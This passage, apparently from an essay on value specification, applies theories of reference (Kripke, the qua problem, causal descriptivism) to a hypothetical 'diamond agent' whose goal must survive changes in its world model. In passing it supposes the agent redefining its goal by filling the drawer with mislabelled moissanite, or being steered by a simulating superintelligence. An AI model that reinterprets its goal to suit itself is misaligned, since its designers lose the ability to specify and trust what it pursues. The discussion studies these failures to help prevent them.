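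P(*C* | *L*, *S*) = P(*C* | *L*).

Once the agent knows what light entered the lens, knowing what stone was there does not improve its prediction of the signal. So an agent looking for the best predictor of the pictures has no reason to go back as far as the stone. "Light of a certain pattern" predicts them at least as well, and better wherever cut glass produced the same pattern. This is why concepts from later in the chain fitted the labels best in the earlier example of the labelled strawberries.

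Collecting samples that reach the agent by different routes partly solves this problem. A photograph depends on visible light, a scratch test on contact with another mineral, and a diffraction image on X-rays. The three chains meet at the stone, so the agent can rule out light and camera signals as the common cause. It can't yet rule out anything earlier than the stone, such as the mine or the pressure that formed the crystal. Adding some laboratory-grown diamonds would eliminate both. But the stones would still share one earlier cause, since each is in the drawer only because somebody decided to label it a diamond. The designers can't vary this, because a stone that nobody had labelled would not be a sample. Reinikainen mentions a similar possibility for witches, who at least shared the social property of being treated as witches.

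A very capable agent might also trace the causal chain too far back. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that a distant superintelligence could simulate agents that cannot tell they are simulated. If the diamond agent took this seriously, it might conclude that the most likely cause of its photographs was a simulator, and the superintelligence could then make that cause whatever it chose.

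The designers therefore have to specify where in the causal chain to stop, or the agent has to ask them. The agent should not treat the links as competing guesses and split its efforts between stones and patterns of light according to their probability, because the designers may know which one they meant and can tell it. Choosing the stone still leaves open which kind matters, since the stone belongs to many kinds. This is known as the qua problem.

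### When the chain drifts

The causal criterion also assumes that a term keeps referring to the same thing as people pass it on. In Kripke's counterexample, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, so the name no longer refers to the emperor when he uses it for the pet. Kripke therefore required anyone who borrows a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from.

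Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar" shows that this requirement is not enough. The name originally applied to part of the African mainland. As Evans tells the story, Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. Unlike the owner of the aardvark, he intended to use the name as others did. Yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island, while a theory that simply followed the chain back to its beginning would imply that it still refers to part of the mainland.

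Devitt explains the change by multiple grounding. Travellers and mapmakers kept applying the name "Madagascar" to the island, and these new groundings eventually outweighed the old ones. During the transition, the name referred partly to each place. Hoefer and Martí accept this. They add that there was probably a period when it was unclear what a particular use of the name referred to, and they see no reason to expect a sharp boundary.

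The same thing could happen to the diamond agent's samples. Suppose a supplier quietly switches to moissanite, and after ten years nine out of ten stones in the drawer labelled "diamond" are moissanite, although everybody has used the label in good faith. If the agent gives all the groundings equal weight, its goal has changed because a supplier cheated. The agent might even change the goal itself. If it values whatever "diamond" comes to refer to, and finds moissanite easier to make, it has an incentive to fill the drawer with mislabelled stones.

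The designers can prevent this by fixing the set of samples on a certain date. Any mistakes in the original set then become permanent, because later groundings can no longer outweigh them. Fixing the set is still the better choice for an agent, as long as the designers check the samples carefully first, because a change in how people use a word gives the agent no reason to want something else, even though it may be a good reason to redraw a map.

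### Whether a model trained on text has a chain

A language model trained only on text has never encountered a diamond, so it has no grounding of its own. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that it may not need any. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so the name he uses refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be referring to anyone, because their pattern would lack the history that connects Luke's word to Peano.

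Training text resembles Luke's sentence in this respect. People wrote it using words that already referred to things, and a model might inherit those connections even if it cannot trace them. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to prove that it does, and they leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense and whether it can have even a minimal intention to use words as that community does.

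Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), is more confident. He assumes that current language models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce can still refer. The obvious objection is that Kripke requires speakers to have certain intentions, which a system without mental states cannot have. Koch distinguishes two versions of this requirement. A speaker might need to intend to use the name as others do, or might only need to have no intention of using it differently. A system with no intentions automatically meets the weaker condition, but so would a random letter generator, so meeting it is not enough to establish reference. The case for inherited reference also depends on how training connects a model's words to the uses in its data.

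Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin. Koch has replied by defending the Kripkean approach. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also criticises the argument, claiming that a model's names are not connected to human chains of communication, though its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

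Two papers from 2026 grant that reference might be inherited but doubt that this settles much. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects that a historical chain does not explain how a model uses the reference it has inherited. For example, a model's internal organisation must explain how it can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee proposes that training converts the relations among words in human writing into stable numerical relations, which give the model a derivative form of reference. This matters for an agent's values because Mandelkern and Linzen asked only whether a model's *words* refer. The word "diamond" in its output might refer to diamond while the internal representation that guides its choices responds to something else, such as descriptions of expensive jewellery.

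Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes having a referent from being able to correct mistakes about it. Suppose a calibrated instrument and a text-only model both report that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead. The two reports mean the same thing and may both be true. But the instrument has logs, standards and later checks that can expose an error, whereas the model may have produced the number only because such numbers are common in similar reports. Its training text may preserve the results of past corrections, but after training ends, a new discrepancy between its output and the world cannot affect that output.

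A text-only agent could therefore have a word that refers to diamond but be unable to carry out the first step of the causal procedure, because it has no samples to retrieve. Most human speakers have a similar problem with trees. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his words still referred to different trees, partly because he deferred to people who could tell them apart. A text-trained agent can likewise defer to a gemmologist or a laboratory if its designers give it access to one. It would then use its training text only to know which word to ask about, and rely on present-day experts and instruments to find the stones.

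## Choosing which of a sample's many kinds the value concerns

Once the diamond agent has traced its photographs to a stone, or asked a gemmologist to bring it one, it still has to work out what the stone is a sample of. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, whom Reinikainen quotes, illustrate the difficulty with an echidna, a spiny Australian animal. Suppose somebody points at one and introduces the word "echidna". The animal is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. If the word applies to everything with the same underlying nature as the sample, it might apply to platypuses, dogs or trout, depending on which nature counts. Philosophers call this the *qua problem* ("qua" is Latin for "as"), because the task is to explain why the speaker has named the animal as an echidna and not as a mammal. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) credits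 Sterelny with introducing the label in 1983.

Nobody seriously doubts that "echidna" means echidnas, and Devitt later wondered whether the problem belonged more to psychology than to philosophy. That may be right for human speakers, who tend to pick the same kind without noticing the alternatives. But designers can't assume that an artificial agent will pick that kind too.

### Three choices in one act of naming

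Sterelny's original paper raised the problem at three points, which Papic (2024) lists separately in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*. The first is whether the speaker named an individual or a kind. Someone who points at a tiger and says "tiger" could be naming that one animal, as parents name a child. If the diamond agent made this mistake, it would guard the stones in the drawer and have no interest in making more.

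If the speaker did name an individual, we still have to determine which one. In Devitt's example, somebody names a cat Nana while she is peering around a corner. The speaker sees only part of her for a moment, yet "Nana" names the whole cat, not the visible part or a brief stage of her life. Similarly, people named the whole Moon long before anyone had seen its far side. An agent that picked the wrong individual might value a diamond's polished surface rather than the whole diamond, and would then cut every stone into slivers to get more surface.

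If the speaker named a kind, someone still has to determine which kind, as with the echidna. This is the main question for the diamond agent, because its designers wanted more diamond, not particular stones.

### What the drawer leaves open

Suppose the drawer contains only clear natural diamonds. Every stone is hard, consists of carbon, formed underground, and has a tetrahedral lattice, in which each atom is bonded to four others. The samples belong to all of these kinds, which make very different goals. For example, an agent that valued carbon could be satisfied with soot.

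It is easy to rule out soot, but carbon-13 diamond is harder. Each stone contains a little carbon-13 among its carbon-12, so the samples fit at least three descriptions:

- diamond made of any isotopes of carbon;
- diamond with roughly the natural mix of isotopes;
- carbon-12 diamond, with the carbon-13 atoms as impurities.

A diamond made almost entirely of carbon-13 belongs only to the first of these kinds. Examining more natural diamonds would not help the agent choose between the kinds, because they all have nearly the same mix of isotopes. The agent also can't rule out that the carbon-13 is an impurity, since Kripke allowed that the original samples of gold might have contained a little fool's gold. If it did regard carbon-13 as an impurity, it would have a reason to take natural diamonds apart and rebuild them without it. In a one-carat diamond, that would mean removing about 10²⁰ of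 the roughly 10²² atoms.

### Adding a description

Devitt and Sterelny answer that a speaker who points at a thing must also, at some level, think of it under a general term such as "animal" or "material object". Kripke attributes a similar view to Peter Geach, who held that anyone who names a man by pointing must mean "that man", since the gesture could equally indicate a nose. Philosophers call this a *hybrid* theory because causal contact and a description together fix the referent. The description does not have to identify the referent by itself, but it must be true and must exclude something, which "that thing" would not. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) provides some evidence from ordinary speech, where it found both descriptive and causal elements in the use of a biological kind term.

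The designers might tell the agent to value "that mineral". This excludes the individual stone, its surface, the light it reflects and the property of being hard. It does not settle whether carbon-13 counts, because the word "mineral" does not specify how many neutrons the atoms have. It may also exclude too much, because mineralogists usually reserve the word for substances formed by geological processes. An agent that applied this definition would not count laboratory-grown diamonds, which perhaps nobody intended.

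The hybrid theory also leads to a regress. "Mineral" needs a referent too, and if a description fixed that referent, the terms in the description also need referents. Papic writes in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* that descriptions "pass the referential buck". Devitt and Sterelny accept that some basic terms must get their referents without descriptions, but they don't explain how those terms avoid the qua problem. Reinikainen adds that children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle", whereas we would expect the opposite order if naming a kind required a broader term. He admits that this is weak evidence about how language began. The regress is still a practical problem for an agent, because "mineral" is a term in its old world model. After an ontology shift, the agent must find out what became of minerals before it can use the word to find out what became of diamonds.

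A false description is worse than a vague one. If cats turned out to be demons, as in Kripke's example, and people had named them as "that animal species", the hybrid theory would imply that there are no cats. To take a less fanciful example, people in the seventeenth century may have had beliefs about light that fitted nothing in front of them, but we still take them to have been talking about light. If the diamond agent's designers had written "that arrangement of indivisible atoms", the discovery of the nucleus would have produced a false loss. They would do better to keep the description short and exclude unwanted kinds by other means.

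### Samples and foils

One way to do this is to record things that are not diamond. Stanford and Kitcher (2000), in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms*, build such a record into their version of the hybrid theory, which Schloeder quotes in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*. They associate a term with a set of samples, a set of *foils* (things to which the term does not apply) and a list of properties φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The term then refers to whatever has the inner constitution that

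- forms part of the total cause of each listed property in each sample, and
- is absent from all the foils.

Foils can exclude a kind even if nobody has a word for the difference. For example, a lump of graphite marked "not diamond" rules out carbon as the valued kind without anyone describing the two lattices.

Leaving the causal condition aside for a moment, the candidates that survive are

{*K* : every sample belongs to *K*, and no foil belongs to *K*}.

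A new sample can exclude only kinds that are too narrow to contain it, and a new foil only kinds that are too broad. For example, the designers need a foil to rule out "physical object", because every diamond they collect is a physical object.

Suppose the agent starts with the drawer of clear natural diamonds and six candidate kinds: diamond that formed underground, clear hard crystals, anything made of carbon, any crystal with a tetrahedral lattice, diamond with the natural isotope mix, and diamond of any isotope. The designers then add objects one at a time.

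| Object added | Filed as | Candidate excluded at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-grown diamond | Sample | Diamond that formed underground |
| Carbonado | Sample | Clear hard crystals |
| Graphite | Foil | Anything made of carbon |
| Silicon crystal | Foil | Any crystal with a tetrahedral lattice |
| Another natural diamond | Sample | None |
| Carbon-13 diamond | Sample | Diamond with the natural isotope mix |
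| Carbon-13 diamond | Foil instead | Diamond of any isotope |

The carbon-13 stone would settle the matter, but the designers can't file it until they have decided whether it is diamond, which is what they wanted to learn from the samples. Before anyone had made such a stone, they could not have tried. Gold is a clearer example of the same difficulty because it has only one stable isotope, so no ordinary sample can show whether "gold" names the element or the isotope.

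Some candidates would remain inseparable whatever the designers added. Anything that supplies a diamond also supplies a momentary stage of a diamond, and Reinikainen concedes that his solution does not decide between them. Every sample available today also fits "diamond until the year 2100, and moissanite afterwards". This example is modelled on Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", a puzzle about which regularities one may project into the future.

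To exclude such candidates, the agent needs a preference for some kinds over others. The philosopher Penelope Maddy proposed that naming favours natural kinds, those that appear in the best scientific explanations. This deals well with the moissanite example. But Papic objects that if a name always picks out the most natural kind, it is hard to see how anyone could name a less natural one. "Gemstone" is probably such a kind, and people do value gemstones.

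### What caused the label

Max Deutsch thinks the causal theory never had a qua problem and so needs no description. In his example, somebody pours hot acid into a glass beaker, and the beaker breaks because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic. Nobody finds this mysterious. Deutsch says the same about Adam, who meets a large animal in a forest and says, "I dub this an 'elephant'." The animal caused him to say this because it was an elephant, not because it was loud or grey, so the word names elephants.

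Deutsch gives no test for which properties of a cause are relevant, so Papic supplies one based on the authors he cites. Let *c* be an event with property *F* that causes an event *e* with property *G*. Then

- *F* is causally relevant if, had *c* not been *F*, *e* would not have been *G*;
- *F* is causally irrelevant if, had *c* not been *F*, *e* would still have been *G*.

The test gives the right result for the acid. The beaker would have survived if the liquid had been cold, but hot water would have broken it too.

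Papic replies that too many properties pass the test. The thickness of the glass and the pressure in the room were also relevant to the breakage, and Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic, or on the other side of the world, or if he had not seen it. An explanation of a breakage can cite several relevant properties, but a word that names a single kind needs exactly one. People often single out one condition as "the cause" of an event, as when they blame a house fire on a candle and not on the oxygen in the room, but their choice depends on their interests.

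Adam's intentions matter as well. If he had already decided to call the next animal he met an "elephant", he would have given a mouse the same name, and being an elephant would fail the test. If he had intended only to hunt the animal, he would not have named it at all. But if his intentions are among the relevant causes, their content presumably helps fix what he named, which leads back to the hybrid theory.

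The objection is convincing, and the diamond samples strengthen it. Suppose a jeweller looks at a stone and writes "diamond" on its envelope. He would have written the same word if the stone had been carbon-13, so the isotope mix is causally irrelevant to the label. This seems to support counting carbon-13 diamond as diamond. But if he judges by eye, he would also have written "diamond" for a good piece of moissanite, so the bonds between the stone's carbon atoms are equally irrelevant. The test only identifies differences the jeweller could detect. With better equipment he could have distinguished all three stones, but what he wrote would then have depended on what he meant by "diamond".

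Other purely causal answers appeal to what happens to the speaker. Richard Miller, from whom Deutsch took the beaker, argued that contact with a kangaroo gives a person the ability to recognise kangaroos, and that this ability determines the kind. Jutronić objects that the person has also met a marsupial, and that people can refer to things they cannot reliably recognise. Maddy looked for the kind in the speaker's brain, in groups of neurons formed by repeated contact with one sort of thing. Jutronić finds this promising, but a cow in the distance can activate the neurons for horses, and a horse in the dark may activate none, so Maddy had to bring in natural kinds. The designers of the diamond agent would have the same problem if they looked for the internal state that the stones produce in it, because good moissanite might produce that state too.

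### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen answers the qua problem by looking at the sample instead of the speaker. He again uses his super-explanatory property, the one that explains most of what people perceive in a kind. Being a cat explains why the animal has whiskers, hunts and looks the way it does, while having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat. Being a mammal explains far fewer of its features.

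He expresses this with nested sets. Let *A* be all the perceivable properties of the animal, and let *C*, *F* and *M* be the properties explained by its being a cat, a feline and a mammal. Then

*M* ⊂ *F* ⊂ *C* ⊆ *A*.

Only *C* contains the great majority of *A*, so "cat" names cats. A speaker can name a broader kind by pointing to more varied samples. If the speaker points at several species and calls each one an "animal", being an animal explains the features they share.

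This works well for most of the diamond agent's candidates. Being made of carbon explains little about the stones, since graphite is also carbon but is soft and black. The tetrahedral arrangement of the carbon explains the stones' hardness, their transparency and the way they bend light, and it does so equally well wherever they formed.

Choosing the kind that explains the most works less well for isotopes, because a narrower kind always explains at least as much as a broader one that contains it. Diamond with the natural isotope mix explains everything that diamond explains, as well as the stones' exact density and how well they conduct heat, both of which depend partly on the isotopes. An agent that follows this rule will therefore exclude carbon-13 diamond. By the same reasoning, a speaker who points at a Siamese cat has named only Siamese cats, since the breed also explains the blue eyes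 and dark ears.

Reinikainen requires only that the property explain the great majority of what the speaker perceives, so both kinds may qualify. He notes in a footnote that there could be two super-explanatory properties, but leaves this for further study, saying that many kinds have only one. That answer works for cats and mammals, but not for the two candidates the agent still has to choose between.

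One repair would be to leave out any detail that doesn't help explain the sample's recorded properties. Neutrons contribute almost nothing to hardness or transparency, so an agent that had recorded only those properties would ignore isotopes and include carbon-13 diamond in the valued kind. If the designers had also weighed the stones precisely and recorded their density, the isotope mix would help explain that density, and the agent would have to keep it. The valued kind would therefore depend on how precisely the designers could weigh the stones. Stanford and Kitcher's formula has the same weakness, because somebody has to choose the list of properties it uses.

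Nature may not determine which of a sample's kinds is relevant either. Iikawa and Sasaki argue in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* that an appeal to essences needs all kinds to form a single hierarchy, so that a speaker can intend one level of it. But scientists recognise different kinds in different disciplines, and some kinds, such as the Newtonian fluid, belong to the hierarchies of both physics and chemistry. Rivat's choice among scales of description raises a similar question for theoretical terms.

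### The kind for which the stones were wanted

Even a perfect solution to the qua problem might give the diamond agent the wrong goal. The solutions are meant to identify the kind that explains the samples or the act of naming them, but the agent needs the kind that explains why somebody wanted them.

Putnam imagined explorers finding animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry. He said that whether these are tigers depends on the context. Reinikainen disagrees, because a different property explains the Martian animals' features, though he grants that a zoo might be just as happy to exhibit them. He may be right about the word "tiger", but if the zoo bought its tigers to attract visitors, an agent working for it should value the Martian animals too.

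Suppose three people have identical drawers of natural diamonds. A machinist wants hard material for cutting tools and would accept boron nitride instead. A collector wants stones that formed underground and would reject a laboratory-grown diamond, even though the same lattice explains its properties. A physicist building a quantum sensor wants diamond with as little carbon-13 as possible, because the magnetism of carbon-13 nuclei causes interference. The best explanation of the stones is the same in all three cases, so the agent can't learn whose drawer it has by studying them.

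Because the two owners want diamond for different reasons, the machinist would add boron nitride to the samples, and the collector would put the laboratory-grown stone among the foils. Foils are therefore most informative when the designers choose objects they would be disappointed to receive, not just objects a chemist would classify differently. An explicit record of the reason for wanting diamond is better still, because it also applies to objects nobody thought to include among the samples or foils.

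### Whether carbon-13 diamond counts

Chemists once faced a similar choice. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table contained over forty substances. Those that shared a place differed in atomic weight, but no chemical method could separate them. One was "Radium G", an end product of radioactive decay now called lead-206. Its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, while that of ordinary lead was 207.1. Soddy predicted that such end products would be lead, but his colleague Alexander Russell believed that Radium G was a different element that happened to be inseparable from lead.

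According to Schloeder, chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade before they settled on one element with several isotopes, apparently without arguing about which was correct. He concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" did not cover the case. Friedrich Waismann called this *open texture*, which means that however carefully people define a word, a situation may arise in which its meaning gives no right answer. Open texture differs from vagueness, because even a pure sample of Radium G would have raised the same question. Schloeder argues that if the samples of lead had already fixed the answer, chemists would have had a fact to discover, but they made a decision instead and did nothing wrong as scientists.

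The historical evidence doesn't quite establish this. Soddy and Russell agreed about the weights and the chemistry, so they might have ignored a question about an old word even if it had an answer. Schloeder replies that scientists should not redefine terms to get rid of inconvenient facts, but relabelling Radium G would have lost no facts as long as everyone knew the new convention. He makes a stronger point when he asks what data could have shown either man to be right. It is hard to think of any, and an agent with a drawer of natural diamonds has the same problem in deciding which of their kinds its value concerns.

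Deferring to later scientists, as Iikawa and Sasaki's proposal would require, would be a poor solution. If chemists had adopted Russell's way of speaking, "carbon" might now name only carbon-12, and an agent that followed their usage would exclude carbon-13 diamond. Its goal would then depend on a convention chemists had adopted for convenience.

The designers' own record is a better guide. Their utility function counted carbon-13 diamond, since it made no exception for heavier atoms, so an agent that adopted either of the narrower kinds would be adding a restriction nobody had asked for. But the designers had not heard of neutrons, so their function is not evidence that they had considered the matter. The agent should therefore count carbon-13 diamond by default and tell the designers that it has done so. The physicist with the quantum sensor would want to overrule this choice.

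## Requiring the successor to play the right causal role

An agent that traces its samples back to a cause will nearly always find one, so it needs a reason to reject causes that its value term was not about. Michael Devitt held that a theoretical term fails to refer when no aspect of reality prompted people to use it. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, objects that this almost never happens. For example, oxygen prompted chemists to talk about phlogiston, so by Devitt's test "phlogiston" refers to oxygen. In conversation, Devitt suggested requiring the aspect of reality to be *appropriate*, but he did not explain what would make it so.

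Causal descriptivism offers an explanation of why "phlogiston" does not refer to oxygen. It holds that a term refers to the cause of certain phenomena only if that cause produces them in roughly the way the old theory described. Chemists thought that burning bodies give off phlogiston, but burning bodies take in oxygen, so oxygen does not produce combustion in the way those chemists described.

### The formula and its conditions

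Psillos states the view as a formula in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). Let Φ be the phenomena that people introduced a term to explain. Then the term refers to *x* if and only if R(*x*), where

R(*x*) = *x* causes Φ and D(*x*).

D is the theory's causal description of how *x* brings about Φ. The referent must both cause Φ and do so in the way D describes.

The formula does not specify what belongs in D. In his earlier work, Psillos wanted it to contain *kind-constitutive* properties, which make a thing the kind of thing it is, as being H₂O does for water. Rivat reconstructs the resulting account as three conditions:

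- **Causal link:** people use the term to pick out a cause of Φ.
- **Satisfaction:** *x* fits the theory's core causal description, which covers whatever a thing must be like to play that part in causing Φ.
- **Tracking:** the core description captures the kind-constitutive properties of *x* that the theory cannot do without when it explains Φ.

An agent can use the conditions as filters. It starts with the candidates {*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ} that are in causal contact with the phenomena, then removes those that do not fit the description. If several remain, the tracking condition should leave only the one whose properties are indispensable to the explanation.

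### Phlogiston, the ether and the electron

"Phlogiston" passes the first condition, because chemists used the word for a cause of combustion and combustion has causes. It fails the second, because the core description requires that phlogiston leave the burning body, and nothing that causes combustion does so.

The same test that correctly rejects phlogiston may wrongly count oxygen as lost. Lavoisier, whose theory replaced phlogiston, wrongly believed that oxygen was the source of all acids. Iikawa and Sasaki argue that if this belief was part of his core description, his word "oxygen" referred to nothing, although we count him among the discoverers of oxygen.

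Psillos thinks that "luminiferous ether" passes this test and refers to the electromagnetic field. Both were supposed to explain how light waves travel at a finite speed, and both were continuous media that stored the light's energy. Rivat objects, following Steven French (2014), that this ignores the ether's mechanical and molecular nature. The verdict therefore depends on whether "mechanical" is part of the description D, and Stanford suspected that Psillos used hindsight to leave it out.

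The electron should be the easy case, but early physicists relied on their mistaken belief that it had a definite position and momentum when they reconstructed a particle's path from its track in a cloud chamber. There is therefore good reason to include that belief in D, and if it is included, nothing in quantum mechanics satisfies D. Psillos replies that scientists generally take care to attach enough description to a term to identify its referent, but not so much that the term cannot survive a change of theory. Hao answers that the electron shows this care is not enough, because physicists could hardly have left out a property that no one had reason to doubt.

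### How much to put in the description

Psillos regards the size of D as the most serious problem for his account, because a detailed description may fit nothing after the next change of theory and a sparse one may fit too much. The table shows what happens when the designers of the diamond agent describe what makes their stones hard, with each row adding a claim to those above it.

| Claim added to D | What fits D once the agent knows about nuclei |
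|---|---|
| The cause is something inside the stone | Almost anything the stone contains |
| It is a lattice in which each atom is bonded to four neighbours | Diamond, silicon and moissanite lattices |
| All the atoms are carbon | Diamond, including carbon-13 diamond and carbonado |
| Carbon atoms have no parts | Nothing |

The designers would want to stop at the third row, but before anyone discovered the nucleus, the fourth claim would have looked just as secure as the third.

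Psillos's requirement that D contain only indispensable properties does not reliably show where to stop. Rivat notes that scientists may learn, perhaps from a later theory, that they could have made the same predictions without a step that once seemed necessary. If the designers had thought that only an indivisible atom could hold its bonds so firmly, they would have called indivisibility indispensable, and they could not have discovered the mistake from their own theory.

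By 2012 Psillos had relaxed the requirement so that D could contain any stable property that helps to identify the referent and contributes to its causal role, even if the property is not part of the referent's nature. His example is chlorine, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated in 1774 and called "dephlogisticated muriatic acid". Humphry Davy later renamed it because he believed it was an element. Psillos thinks that both men were studying the same gas and that Davy refined the term's reference. Borge (2017), in *Does Causal Descriptivism Solve the Problem of Reference of Theoretical Terms?*, replies that we would more naturally say that dephlogisticated muriatic acid does not exist.

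Borge concludes that requiring a term's referent to have the kind-constitutive properties is too strict, while requiring only stable contingent ones is too lenient. To show that fitting a causal role is not enough for reference, he imagines a world in which chairs are natural objects and whatever holds them together is too small to see. Scientists there infer that nails join the parts, and they correctly describe every property by which nails would hold a chair together. But screws hold the chairs together, and they do so by those same properties. Borge thinks the scientists' word "nails" does not refer to the screws.

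Even if the scientists were talking about screws all along and had mistaken them for nails, the example identifies a risk for the diamond agent. If D mentions only the features of the lattice that make a stone hard, moissanite may satisfy it, and the agent would show false persistence. Adding the nature of the lattice to D would prevent this, provided the designers already know what that nature is.

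### Letting someone correct the description

Putnam's principle of charity allows D to contain mistakes, as long as the speaker would have accepted a reasonable correction. Cummiskey instead allows for mistakes by borrowing Richard Boyd's idea of a *theory-constitutive metaphor*, a comparison that guides research before anyone can describe its subject literally. A term introduced through such a metaphor refers if later research finds something that prompted its use and is roughly similar to what the metaphor implies. This leaves more room for error than a list of properties, but "roughly similar" is no easier to apply than "reasonable".

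If an agent's designers are still available, it can make Putnam's principle more definite by asking them questions in advance. It could ask whether the stones would still be diamond if carbon atoms turned out to have parts, or if the stones turned out to contain no carbon. The agent would learn from the answers which corrections its designers accept. But this only works for discoveries that someone thinks to ask about, and few people would have thought to ask whether an electron could lack a definite position.

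Iikawa and Sasaki leave the correction to a later theory, which supplies the core causal description. To connect the old word to the new one, they separately require that earlier and later speakers share some descriptions, and that the later core description explain the properties those descriptions mention. Lavoisier and modern chemists agree, for example, that a certain experiment produces oxygen, and modern chemistry explains why it does. It doesn't have to explain Lavoisier's claim about acids, because modern chemists don't share that claim.

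Reinikainen has objected that a theory of this kind must allow later speakers to be wrong about what earlier ones meant. Iikawa and Sasaki describe two ways this could happen. The later core description might be false or fit more than one kind. Or historians might be wrong about which experiment Lavoisier performed, and the real one might not have produced oxygen.

These safeguards are weaker for an artificial agent. Iikawa and Sasaki count a future theory as relevant if its users are disposed to think that they mean the same thing as the earlier speakers. After an ontology shift, the agent is the later user, so its own dispositions help determine what its old goal was. If it finds moissanite easier to make than diamond, it has a motive to emphasise the descriptions that the two share. Hao separately objects that the account doesn't tie a term to the observed phenomena that gave scientists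 reason to believe in its referent.

The new theory should still have to explain the old descriptions. If the agent's new model contains a lattice of nuclei and electrons but can't explain why the stones in the drawer scratch glass, the agent has probably found the wrong lattice or modelled it badly.

### Staying within the range of the theory

Rivat tries to determine how much D should include without waiting for the next theory. He adds a restriction to Psillos's account, that a term can refer to something only if we can specify that thing within the range where the theory makes accurate predictions. This might be a range of sizes, energies, speeds or temperatures. The description that fixes the referent must also stay within this range, so claims that go beyond it do not affect what the term refers to.

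Suppose a theory describes a material as a lattice of blocks of size *a*, and its predictions fail when *a* is a millionth of a metre or less. Then its terms do not refer to blocks that small, whatever the theory implies about them. Similarly, Rutherford's "atomic nucleus" referred to a small, dense region of positive charge but not to the individual neutrons in it, because the particles he fired at metal foils could not reveal such fine detail.

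For example, Galileo's "heaviness" has a different candidate referent at each scale, and the restriction selects one. Galileo took heaviness to be an internal quality of falling bodies. Newton's force between each body and the Earth explains what Galileo observed, but it is not an internal quality, so on Psillos's original account "heaviness" does not refer to it.

Rivat rewrites Galileo's law to show its limits. Let *z* be the height of a falling body above the ground and *g* the constant acceleration that Galileo's law assigns to it. Without knowing the next theory, a physicist can allow for small deviations that grow with height:

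d²*z*/d*t*² = −*g* (1 + *a*₁ *z*/*z*₀ + *a*₂ (*z*/*z*₀)² + …).

The length *z*₀ is a *cut-off*, a height near which the law becomes unreliable, and *a*₁, *a*₂, … are unknown numbers. Physicists call a law with explicit limits like this an *effective theory*. Far below the cut-off, *z*/*z*₀ is tiny, so the extra terms hardly matter, whatever causes them.

We can check this against Newton's law. For a body at height *z* above an Earth of mass *M* and radius *R*, the acceleration is

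−*GM*/(*R* + *z*)² = −*g* (1 − 2*z*/*R* + 3(*z*/*R*)² − …), with *g* = *GM*/*R*²,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The cut-off is therefore the radius of the Earth, and the unknown numbers are −2, 3 and so on. For a stone on a 100-metre tower, the first correction changes the acceleration by about three parts in 100,000.

A physicist who had never heard of Newton's law could have estimated the cut-off. At a height of one kilometre, the acceleration is about 0.031 per cent lower than on the ground. If we guess that *a*₁ has a size of about 1, *z*₀ is roughly 3,200 kilometres. The true value, the Earth's radius, is about 6,400 kilometres, but the estimate is good enough to show that towers are well within the law's range and the Moon is far outside it.

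Within this range, the Earth's pull on each kilogram is practically the same everywhere, so one can describe it without mentioning the Earth. Rivat concludes that "heaviness" refers to a large-scale property of bodies near the ground, and that Newton's force can be reinterpreted as that property at this scale. Galileo's and Newton's descriptions apply to different ranges, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

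This neatly avoids choosing between Galileo and Newton, but Rivat admits that it leaves metaphysical details to fill in. A relation between a stone and the Earth does not obviously become a property of the stone when we stop mentioning the Earth. An agent that valued heavy objects and thought their heaviness was internal to them might ship them to the Moon, expecting to keep what it valued, but they would have only about a sixth of their weight there. So an agent that adopts Rivat's restriction should record the range along with the value, and check again before acting outside that range.

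Because of this restriction, Rivat concludes that "luminiferous ether" refers to nothing. "Light wave" does refer, since the evidence for it did not depend on which medium a physicist believed in. "Phlogiston" also refers to nothing, but Rivat thinks "principle of combustion" could have referred if chemists had used it to mean only some chemical agent exchanged in burning. When oxygen replaced phlogiston, an agent that valued whatever is exchanged in burning would have kept its object, while one that valued what burning bodies release would have lost it.

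### Describing how to do the experiment

Rivat's method works best when the old theory was accurate in some range of conditions. According to Priestley's theory of "dephlogisticated air", air is fit to breathe because it absorbs phlogiston from the lungs. Hao points out that this is not true in any range of sizes or temperatures. Rivat's method therefore cannot explain how Priestley referred to the oxygen in his jar.

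Hao therefore includes the experiment itself in D, which describes both the causal properties people attributed to the referent and the conditions under which it appeared to have them. She builds on Robert Nola's proposal that scientists attribute to a thing the power to cause certain observations *in certain circumstances*. For Priestley's gas, the properties include making a candle burn with unusual strength, and the conditions include the way he obtained the gas from mercuric oxide. Both parts of the description remain exactly true in modern chemistry, so D can be demanding without going out of date.

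The same method rescues the electron. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum:

Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2,

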